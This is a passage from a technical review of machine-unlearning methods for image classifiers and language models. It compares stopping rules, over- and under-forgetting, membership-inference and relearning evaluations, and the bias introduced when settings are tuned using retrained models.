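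During unlearning, EGUP compares the model's loss on the true answer with its loss on the proxy answer. If the true answer has become less likely than the proxy, a penalty discourages further forgetting. The paper first describes the rule this way, but its pseudocode and the accompanying explanation apply the penalty in the opposite case. The first description fits the reported results better. When the model forgot 1% of the authors, the penalty stayed at zero throughout. The opposite rule would probably have triggered it at the start, when the true answers were still very likely.

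EGUP also pushes harder on examples that look unlike the retain set. It measures the cosine similarity s between each example's embedding and the average embedding of the retain set, and gives the example a weight proportional to

exp(k × e^(−s))

If two forgotten examples have similarities of 0.1 and 0.9, the first gets 1.6 times the weight of the second when k = 1 and about 146 times the weight when k = 10. The developer's choice of k can therefore matter more than the similarities.

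The proxy answers seem realistic on TOFU. Liu and colleagues found that a retrained model's loss was about the same on the proxies as on the true answers to the forgotten questions. Larger generators gave closer matches. Producing the proxies took about 15 seconds.

Results after unlearning were mixed. The table shows forget quality on Llama-2-7B for four base methods, with and without EGUP.

| Base method | 5% forgotten: alone | 5% forgotten: with EGUP | 10% forgotten: alone | 10% forgotten: with EGUP |
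|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| NPO | below 0.00001 | 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| Gradient difference | below 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 0.00008 | 0.96 | below 0.00001 | 0.34 |

With 5% forgotten, the last combination nearly matched the retrained model's utility (0.620 against 0.625), compared with 0.591 without EGUP. But EGUP failed the forget-quality test with every other base method, and the pattern was the same on the smaller model, Phi-1.5.

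EGUP did not reliably prevent over-forgetting either. After unlearning 5% of the authors using gradient difference with EGUP, the model gave answers that had no overlap with the forgotten ones (a ROUGE-L score of 0), while the retrained model scored 0.39. ROUGE-L measures shared wording, so a model never trained on an author can still score well by phrasing its answer in the usual way. On MUSE's news articles, adding EGUP to gradient difference reduced the score for knowledge of the retain set from 22.4 to 0.

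The penalty slows forgetting but doesn't end the run. The developer still has to choose the penalty's weight μ, k, the learning rate and the number of steps. The examples in the prompt also require a model that never learned the forgotten facts. TOFU has one because its facts are invented, so the model doesn't know them before fine-tuning. A developer who wants to remove something learned in pretraining would need another source of uninformed answers.

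### Stopping when the two goals conflict

A different kind of rule stops when further forgetting must harm the retain set. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, call their method HAMU. Let g_f and g_r be the gradients of the loss on the forget set and the retain set. A small change Δw in the parameters changes the two losses by approximately g_f·Δw and g_r·Δw. At each step, HAMU solves the following problem:

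minimise g_r·Δw, subject to g_f·Δw ≥ Q and ‖Δw‖ ≤ R

In words, it must raise the forget loss by at least Q with a step no longer than R, and it chooses the step that is best for the retain set. The difficulty depends on κ = g_r·g_f. If κ is large, the two gradients point in similar directions, and raising one loss tends to raise the other. Chen and colleagues prove that no allowed step can meet the forgetting requirement without raising the retain loss when κ exceeds

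κ₂ = √(‖g_r‖²‖g_f‖² − Q²‖g_r‖² / R²)

The method then stops. R is the learning rate η times ‖g_r‖. If both gradients have length 1, κ is the cosine of the angle between them and the threshold becomes √(1 − (Q/η)²).

| Q/η | Threshold κ₂ | HAMU stops when the angle between the gradients is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 14° |
| 0.5 (their usual value) | 0.87 | 30° |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 64° |

If a developer demands faster forgetting, the method therefore stops at a milder conflict. Chen and colleagues let the user choose Q. In their image experiments, the increase in forget loss over a run of fixed length was almost exactly proportional to Q. The effect of Q is thus very predictable, but the developer still has to decide how large the increase should be.

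They demonstrate the stopping rule on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with a forget set drawn half from one class and half from all the remaining images. Over 25 epochs the conflict grew, and the rule ended the run soon after performance on the retain set began to decline. Because the rule triggered slightly late in one case, they suggest stopping a small margin ε before the threshold, though this margin must also be chosen.

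The language-model experiment tested the updates on Llama-2-7B with a version of TOFU. The estimated conflict was about 50% higher when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forgotten text. In both settings, HAMU raised the forget loss and lowered the retain loss, and did so better than the other methods tested.

The rule helps protect against damage, but it doesn't estimate the retrained model's forget error. If the retain set contains near-copies of the forgotten text, HAMU will tend to stop early, which is right because a retrained model would also predict that text well. If the forgotten facts have little in common with the retain set, the gradients may never conflict enough to stop HAMU. It then runs for the maximum number of steps and may raise the forget loss far above the retrained model's.

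### Adding layers until memorization falls

In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) stop when the model no longer reproduces the forgotten text. Their method, FOM-UL, works as follows:

1. For each layer, divide the length of the forget-loss gradient by the length of the retain-loss gradient. A high ratio means that changing the layer should affect the forget set more than the retain set.
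2. Select up to k layers whose ratio exceeds a threshold τ, and freeze the rest.
3. Train the selected layers to forget the forget set, keep the retain set and move away from the original model's predictions on the forgotten text.
4. Measure verbatim memorization. If it is still too high, add the layer with the next highest ratio and train again.

The example threshold is a verbatim memorization score of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale. Starting with a few layers limits the damage if the forget set needs only a small change. On TOFU, Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.58 before unlearning and 0.12 after, and its score on the retain set stayed the same.

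The final score of 0.12 is above the example threshold of 0.05, so this run presumably used a looser threshold or reached its limit on training. A threshold of 0.05 may also be too low. In the MUSE results above, the retrained models scored the equivalent of 0.21 on news and 0.14 on books, so a developer who kept adding layers until the score reached 0.05 would have over-forgotten in both cases. The right value will depend on the model and the text.

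Besides the memorization threshold, the developer sets k, τ, three learning rates and the length of training. The pseudocode also checks a privacy score before deciding whether to add another layer:

(attack score on the unlearned model − attack score on the retrained model) / attack score on the unlearned model

A developer can't calculate the privacy score without a retrained model. The remaining scores, for memorization and utility, don't show whether the model now assigns the forgotten text a suspiciously low probability. Ranjan and colleagues interpret a strongly negative privacy score as a sign of over-forgetting.

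### When stopping earlier doesn't help

A stopping rule assumes that the model passes through a good state during unlearning. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, found a case where this apparently didn't happen. They measured the answer margin, the log probability of the correct token minus that of the most likely wrong one, at the position in each answer where the model was most uncertain.

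On Llama-3.2-1B with 10% of TOFU's authors forgotten, the retrained model's average margin was −4.0, so the correct token typically had about 2% of the probability of the most likely alternative. After NPO, the average margin was −2.0, which corresponds to about 13%. Across 14 unlearning methods and three model sizes, the margin stayed above the retrained model's in 41 of 42 results. The exception was gradient difference on the largest model, which had lost its general usefulness.

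Yin and colleagues argue that longer training won't close this gap. Many methods push less on a token as it becomes unlikely, and the retain-set loss holds the model back, so the two forces settle into a balance. Their remedy, margin calibration, gives an already unlearned model a short extra round of training with a loss that keeps pushing while the margin is above a target. For one token, this loss is

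(1/a) × ln(1 + e^(a(m − m*)))

where m is the model's margin, m* is the target and a, which they set to 5, controls how sharply the push switches on. In the main version, m* comes from the retrained model. A second term, with a weight of 0.05, keeps the model's answers to unrelated instructions close to the retrained model's.

This extra training overshot badly. On Llama-3.2-1B, the average margin ended 30.8 below the retrained model's, and average utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11. A second version, for developers without a retrained model, takes its targets from the original model instead. With this version, average utility fell even lower, to 0.07. The original unlearned models would have scored 0.44 for utility with OpenUnlearning's evaluator instead of 0.27, so a developer can't safely copy a minimum utility score from another paper.

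Yin and colleagues then tested whether less training would preserve more utility. They tried 20 and 40 steps instead of their default 80, and also tried stopping when the margin was 2, 5 or 10 below the retrained model's. The table shows the utility of five models, each already unlearned with a different method. SimNPO and CRNPO are variants of NPO, and UNDIAL trains the model towards a flattened version of its original predictions.

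| Extra training | Gradient difference | NPO | SimNPO | UNDIAL | CRNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.109 | 0.211 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.040 |
| 20 steps | 0.000 | 0.138 | 0.005 | 0.151 | 0.023 |
| 40 steps | 0.000 | 0.130 | 0.032 | 0.229 | 0.058 |
| Stop at 2 below | 0.000 | 0.183 | 0.079 | 0.233 | 0.076 |
| Stop at 5 below | 0.000 | 0.236 | 0.002 | 0.197 | 0.091 |
| Stop at 10 below | 0.000 | 0.212 | 0.010 | 0.232 | 0.042 |
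| Weight of second term 0.2 | 0.221 | 0.198 | 0.163 | 0.198 | 0.092 |
| Weight of second term 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.242 | 0.085 | 0.222 | 0.100 |

For gradient difference, all five attempts to stop before the full 80 steps gave a utility of zero, which was worse than running all 80, although three of them used the retrained model to decide when to stop. The damage apparently happens early, and later training may repair some of it. Yin and colleagues conclude that the extra training changes the wrong parts of the model, so adjusting its length doesn't help.

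Raising the weight of the second term from the default of 0.05 to 0.2 doubled utility to 0.221. It also made the forgotten answers harder to recover. After an attacker trained the model on 20 forgotten examples, the overlap between its output and the other forgotten answers was 0.049, compared with 0.158 at the default weight. For SimNPO, the same change raised this overlap from 0.025 to 0.187 and slightly lowered utility. The paper therefore keeps 0.05 as the general default and treats a higher weight as an adjustment for particular families of methods. The developer still has to choose the weight, along with the number of steps or the stopping depth.

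## What happens when the target is wrong

An error target that is too low leaves the forgotten examples detectable as training data. A target that is too high also makes them detectable, because the model does worse on them than on examples it has never seen. The model often does worse on other data too.

Too much forgetting can expose the forgotten examples, because an attacker can find them just by looking for examples on which the model is suspiciously bad. Before rewinding, SCRUB left forgotten CIFAR-10 images easier to identify in this way than they had been in the original model. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house led far more people to look at it.

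One method can make both errors at once. Dolgova and Stich used random relabelling to make a vision transformer forget half of the nines in the SVHN house-number images. The model still classified 90.3% of those nines correctly, compared with 74.9% after retraining, so by this measure it had forgotten too little. But a membership attack labelled 99.9% of them as unseen, compared with 29.9% for the retrained model, which had never seen them. The model's top answer was usually still correct, but presumably with far less confidence than for an ordinary unseen nine. A developer would therefore increase the strength if guided by accuracy but reduce it if guided by the attack.

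### Six methods tuned without the retrained model

The couch experiment is a good test of guessed targets because Dolgova and Stich tuned every method without using the retrained model. For each method, they used their own method's selection rule and chose the candidate with the lowest forget accuracy among those with over 90% accuracy on the whole retain set and over 70% on the retained couches. If no candidate passed both limits, they chose the one with the highest accuracy on the retain set. They justify the limits by noting that large image classifiers usually fit their retained training data well both before and after retraining, so a developer can expect high accuracy on that data without retraining a model to check.

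Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the retain set alone. SalUn is a form of random relabelling that changes only the parameters most sensitive to the forget set. AMUN slightly alters copies of the images in the forget set so that the model misclassifies them, then trains the model on these copies with the wrong labels it gave.

| Method | Accuracy on forgotten couches | Accuracy on kept couches | Accuracy on new couches | Forgotten couches that the attack labelled as unseen |
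|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 47.4% | 99.7% | 49.6% | 71.3% |
| Random relabelling | 73.2% | 88.2% | 50.2% | 84.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 95.2% | 58.6% | 28.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% | 65.7% |
| Influence Unlearning | 70.6% | 74.6% | 32.0% | 69.1% |
| SalUn | 67.2% | 81.2% | 43.0% | 84.0% |
| AMUN | 67.4% | 87.0% | 54.4% | 45.3% |

All six methods forgot too little, leaving forget accuracy about 20 to 32 points too high, even though the rule favours more forgetting. Gradient ascent and Influence Unlearning also made the model worse at recognising new couches, lowering its accuracy on them by about 18 points.

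The usual summary scores barely reflect this damage because couches make up only 1% of the test set. Accuracy on the whole test set was 71.5% after Influence Unlearning, compared with 72.1% after retraining.

Gradient ascent scored 66.6% on the kept couches, slightly below the rule's 70% minimum. A gentler setting should have passed, but it would probably have forgotten even less.

When Dolgova and Stich repeated the experiment with five other classes, gradient ascent erred in both directions.

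| Class | Forgotten images: retrained | Forgotten images: gradient ascent | Kept images: gradient ascent | New images: retrained | New images: gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | 47.4% | 68.6% | 66.6% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Shark | 54.9% | 62.9% | 56.6% | 43.3% | 20.0% |
| Oak tree | 61.1% | 65.0% | 64.4% | 57.3% | 35.0% |
| Hamster | 72.7% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 41.4% |
| Apple | 79.3% | 67.4% | 71.0% | 82.0% | 52.0% |
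| Road | 86.1% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 88.0% | 62.8% |

The correct forget accuracy ranged from 47% to 86% across classes, but gradient ascent always finished between 62% and 69%. It under-forgot the first three classes and over-forgot the last three, missing the correct accuracy by about 12 points on average. A developer who aimed for the same accuracy in every class could have done about as well.

The 70% limit is probably responsible. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forgotten and kept images of a class by similar amounts, so a limit on one was in effect a target for the other. Influence Unlearning was much less predictable under the same rule, with a forget accuracy of 0.2% for oak trees and 99.0% for roads.

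Even reaching the correct forget accuracy doesn't guarantee a good result. When the forget set was 90% of the couches, Influence Unlearning left forget accuracy at 19.2%, only 2 points above the retrained model's. But the model correctly classified just 17.6% of the couches in the retain set, compared with 98.8% after retraining. Its accuracy on the whole retain set was still 97.8%.

### Why the damage concentrates near the forget set

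Dolgova and Stich explain this pattern with simple models in which the features stay fixed. In linear regression, as explained earlier, T steps of gradient ascent with learning rate η move the parameters only along the forgotten example's features x_f and multiply its residual r by

G = (1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T

To do this, the steps must have moved the parameters by (G − 1) r x_f / ‖x_f‖². For another example of the same length with cosine similarity s to x_f, the prediction therefore shifts by

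(G − 1) r s

In a large dataset, retraining without one example hardly changes the model. Compared with retraining, the expected squared error on a kept example thus rises by about

(G − 1)² s² σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. If G is 2, the increase is 0.81σ² for a kept example with similarity 0.9 and 0.01σ² for one with similarity 0.1. The learning rate and number of steps appear only in G. Lowering either reduces the damage everywhere by the same factor, but it also reduces the forgetting, and the most similar examples still suffer 81 times as much.

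The corresponding result for random relabelling applies to logistic regression with enough parameters to fit all the training data. With one forgotten example and no weight decay (a penalty that shrinks parameters), a kept example's log-odds shift by s times the change in the forgotten example's log-odds.

Suppose a forgotten example and a kept example both start with log-odds of 4, or a 98% probability of the correct answer, and retraining would lower the forgotten one to 1, or 73%. Even if a developer stopped exactly there, lowering the forgotten example's log-odds by 3, the kept example would fall by 2.4, to 1.6, if its similarity to the forgotten one were 0.8. Its probability would drop to 83%, whereas retraining would have left it at 98%. Stopping earlier would protect the kept example but leave the forgotten one above its target, so no single strength setting can fix both.

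Many methods try to repair such damage by training on the retain set. Dolgova and Stich prove that, in the same simplified setting, training on the whole retain set eventually restores the retrained model's predictions for the retained examples, but not necessarily for new ones, so a developer who checked only the retain set would miss the remaining errors. A new example can be a combination of retained and forgotten examples. The random labels teach the model even odds for the forgotten part, so that part contributes nothing to the prediction. If a retrained model would have given log-odds of 4, with 1 coming from the forgotten part, the unlearned model gives 3.

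The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. On new images of couches, random relabelling was slightly more accurate than retraining, but on new images from the other five classes it was 3.6 to 9.5 points less accurate. The largest differences from retraining were among the images most similar to the forget set, in both the retain set and the test set. The researchers conclude that the forgotten images need better training targets, which is why their own method uses a local teacher.

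### When the average is right

Even if the average forget error is correct, individual images can still be exposed. An attacker with a single rule for all images might miss them, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built an attack with a separate rule for each image. For one image, it works as follows:

1. Train many models that learned the image and then unlearned it, and many that never saw it.
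2. Record each model's probability p for the correct label and convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit a bell curve to the values from each group.
4. Calculate the same value for the model under attack and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

The probability that the model unlearned the image is the height of the first curve divided by the sum of the two heights. If the curves have means of 4 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 3.5 gives 73%. The attack works equally well if the unlearned models have the lower mean, so it can detect both under-forgetting and over-forgetting.

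The researchers trained 256 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and unlearned 40 different forget sets from each, which gave 10,240 unlearned models. Each forget set held 200 images from one class. They used half of the models to build the attack and the other half to test it, and discarded runs that failed the unlearning method's own criteria. For SCRUB, forget accuracy had to be close to accuracy on held-out images of the same class, so the remaining runs roughly met the kind of average target a developer could set.

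Before unlearning, both the new per-example attack and an ordinary one were right more than 78% of the time. The two best methods, SCRUB and one that pushes parameters towards zero while fine-tuning, lowered the ordinary attack's accuracy to below 55%, but the per-example attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. If the ordinary attack were right 54% of the time, the per-example attack would be right 58% to 62% of the time.

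The risk also varied between images. Unlearning made most of them harder to identify, but every method made some easier to identify. Hayes and colleagues found the same problem in the retain set. SCRUB left more than half of the retained images more exposed, and NegGrad+ left nearly 70% more exposed. The extra training on these images probably caused the model to overfit them. One person's deletion request could therefore reduce the privacy of people who never asked for deletion.

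Whether unlearning protects an image also depends on chance. For one forgotten image, the attack's estimated probability that the model had trained on it averaged above 90%, but the attack gave the wrong answer for 10 of the 100 models tested. These models differed only in the order of their training batches. A developer therefore can't infer from one successful run that the same settings will protect the image next time.

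These results assume a strong attacker who knows the training method and can train many similar models. The classifiers also trained on half the usual data without the usual random image alterations, which probably made them memorise more. Weaker attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so they may be adequate for comparing methods even though they understate the risk. Even the strong attack can miss traces when its bell curves fit badly. In one constructed example, it was right 58% of the time, while a version that made no assumption about the curve's shape was right nearly 80%.

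The same paper shows why one stopping point doesn't suit every example. The researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 they had made up, which contained random strings, invented private information or false answers. They then unlearned one of these three kinds at a time. With one method, the attack's accuracy on random strings was lowest after two epochs. By the tenth, it was back to its level before unlearning, because the model now assigned the strings unusually low probability. For private information and false answers, the attack's accuracy stayed at or above about 80%.

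Hayes and colleagues also tried giving each random string its own stopping point. They set the targets using models that had never seen the strings, and stopped updating on a string once its probability had fallen to its target. Many strings kept getting less likely after that, probably because unlearning the others taught the model to assign a low probability to any random string. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time. Correct targets for individual examples were not enough here, because the method couldn't change one example without affecting the rest.

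A later audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues found similar gaps between accuracy and exposure. On CIFAR-100, with a randomly chosen forget set, the lower bound on ε was 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by retain-set training and 81.5 for retain-set training alone. It was 142.5 for a Hessian-based method whose proof assumes a convex loss, although the network's loss was not convex. On Shakespeare's text, the bound for gradient ascent followed by retain-set training was only 0.17.

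In the Shakespeare tests, exposure could also depend strongly on the settings. One method alternated ordinary training on the retain set with ascent steps on the forget set. When it took an ascent step after every ordinary one, the bound was 13.15. Tripling the weight of the ascent steps lowered it to 9.97, and continuing them for seven epochs instead of four lowered it to 10.38, but doing both lowered it to 0.17. Accuracy was about the same at nearly every setting, so a developer who tuned by accuracy would have had little reason to choose both changes.

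### The right error without removal

A language model can reach a preset error target and still hold the knowledge it was meant to forget. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with a target set without a retrained model. They paired TOFU questions with wrong answers and measured how much the wording of those answers overlapped with that of the correct ones. The overlap averaged 0.197, and they stopped unlearning when a model's answers reached that level. This target is stricter than it may look, since Liu and colleagues' retrained model scored 0.39, though on a different model and a larger TOFU forget set.

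They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set, or about four questions, and tested them on the rest. The table gives the percentage overlap with the correct answers. DPO trains a model to prefer a substitute answer, and SSIUU is the method the paper proposes.

| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 14.0% | 88.0% |
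| DPO | 19.6% | 87.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 19.5% | 48.7% |
| Gradient difference | 19.3% | 45.4% |
| SSIUU | 17.8% | 31.8% |

The original model scored 90.4%. The model unlearned with RMU had apparently forgotten the most, but it recovered nearly all of the knowledge. Some of the increase could come from learning how TOFU answers are usually worded, which a retrained model would also learn from the same four questions. But SSIUU's score increased much less, which suggests that learning the wording can't explain most of RMU's increase.

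The researchers ran a similar test with multiple-choice questions about celebrities, stopping unlearning when accuracy fell to the 33% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten facts, Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered up to 68.4% of the questions it had previously got wrong. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 unrelated instructions instead corrected at most 33.3% of its wrong answers, which new guesses could explain. But the same unrelated fine-tuning corrected 63.6% on Qwen-2.5 after gradient ascent, which guessing can't easily explain.

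To find out why, Yang and colleagues estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of a forgotten answer. They multiplied the neuron's activation by the gradient of that probability. Existing methods had mostly strengthened the neurons that suppressed the answer, while many of those that supported it remained. Further training can disrupt the suppression and let the answer return. SSIUU penalises new suppression, so it has to weaken the neurons that support the answer.

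The model's intermediate layers also showed a sign of the Streisand effect. The researchers used the activations in these layers to choose between the right answer and a random wrong one. After unlearning with gradient difference, this choice was right only about 20% of the time in some of the later layers, compared with 50% by chance. Reversing the choice in those layers would have given the right answer about 80% of the time, even though the model's final accuracy had met the target.

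Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, turn the speed of relearning into a score. They train the unlearned model on the forget set again and add up how far its error is from its final level at each step:

delay = Σ (error after t relearning steps − final error), from t = 0 to K

Suppose two models both start with a forget error of 50% and have a final error of 0%. The first model's error falls to 10%, 2% and 0% over three steps, giving a delay of 62 points, while the second's falls to 40%, 30% and 20%, giving a delay of 140 points. The first model probably kept more of what it had learned, even though both started with the same forget error.

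Tran and Woo design their method to make this delay as long as possible. But for a privacy request, this has the same problem as maximising the forget error. A retrained model that knows other couches should learn the deleted ones quickly, so a very long delay could be a sign of over-forgetting. The correct delay is the retrained model's, which the developer doesn't know.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, explain how two models can agree now and differ after more training. Let φ(x) be the features in a network's last layer before the output. If a developer updates only the output layer on an example x_i, the prediction for another example x_j changes by

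−η (φ(x_i)·φ(x_j)) g

where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction for x_i. If the two models make the same predictions, g is the same for both, but φ(x_i)·φ(x_j) may not be. Suppose this product is 0.9 for two forgotten couches in the unlearned model and 0.2 in the retrained one. Relearning the first couch then changes the prediction for the second 4.5 times as much in the unlearned model.

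Matching the retrained model can require learning something new. In one constructed dataset, a simple shortcut predicts the label for every example. A more complex pattern also predicts the label in the retain set, but it predicts the opposite label in the forget set, and these effects cancel out in the full data. The original model therefore learns only the shortcut, while the retrained model relies on the complex pattern. This happens no matter how small the forget set is.

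Random relabelling doesn't reach the retrained model's balance between the shortcut and the complex pattern. The ratio of the shortcut's strength to the complex pattern's approaches (1 − ε)/(2ε), where ε is the forget set's share of the data, with or without training on the retain set. For a forget set of 1%, this limit is 49.5, while under retraining the ratio approaches zero. Gradient ascent can reach the retrained model's balance, but in some cases it takes nearly as long as retraining.

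Dolgova and colleagues then compared the features of real networks. They removed 20 of CIFAR-100's classes from a small vision transformer and tested eight unlearning methods, most of which did well on the usual scores. None closely recovered the retrained model's features on the forget set. To test relearning, they froze each network's features and trained a new output layer on the retain set and half of the forget set. Networks whose features differed more from the retrained model's generally also differed more from it in accuracy on the forgotten images.

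Missing features also made the networks less useful for other tasks. With a new output layer trained to recognise 102 kinds of flowers, the retrained network was 90.3% accurate and the original 89.7%, compared with 75.5% after random relabelling and 80.4% after SalUn. Influence Unlearning kept accuracy at 89.7%, but mainly because it left the features almost unchanged, which defeats the purpose of a deletion request.

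These correlations don't prove that the features caused the differences. However, adding the missing features to the SalUn network restored most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on photographs of pets, while adding random features did not. This is good evidence that the features matter, but the comparison used 20 runs of each method, and calculating which features are missing requires retrained models. A developer without a retrained model can still test how quickly a network relearns forgotten data, but can't determine how quickly it should relearn it.

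### Comparisons tuned with the missing model

Tran and Woo note that researchers commonly judge unlearning by how close the result is to a retrained model. This is reasonable for scoring a finished model, but it becomes misleading when researchers also use it to choose the settings, because users of the method won't have a retrained model to compare against.

Gradient ascent shows how large the effect could be. As its learning rate rises, forget accuracy falls from nearly 100% towards zero, so a researcher with the retrained models could choose a learning rate for each class that nearly matched their forget accuracy, about 47% for couches and 86% for roads. In the published scores, the method would appear to match retraining almost perfectly on forget accuracy in every class, but the match would come from the researcher's adjustments. Under the rule that didn't use the retrained model, gradient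 ascent missed by 12 points on average.

Random variation adds to the bias. Suppose a researcher tries 15 settings, all of which give the correct forget accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. A typical run misses the target by 4 points, but the closest of the 15 misses by only about 0.4. If the researcher reports that run, the method looks ten times as accurate as it will be when someone reuses that setting. This selection favors methods with more settings to search and methods whose results vary widely.

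Among the papers discussed earlier, Muizz and colleagues, Yin and colleagues, and *Attribute-to-Delete* used retrained models to choose settings or targets. Kurmanji and colleagues, Alon and Dar, and Shamsian and colleagues avoided this by relying on held-out data or the original model's accuracy, and Foster and colleagues avoided it by tuning on one class before testing on others. These papers are not a random sample, so they show that some serious comparisons use retrained models to make these choices, but not how common this is across the field.

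Tuning without a retrained model makes a comparison more realistic, but the result depends on the selection rule. If Dolgova and Stich had required only 50% accuracy on the kept couches instead of 70%, gradient ascent would probably have come much closer to the correct forget accuracy for couches but damaged the kept ones more. For roads, where gradient ascent had already forgotten too much, the same change would have made both errors worse.
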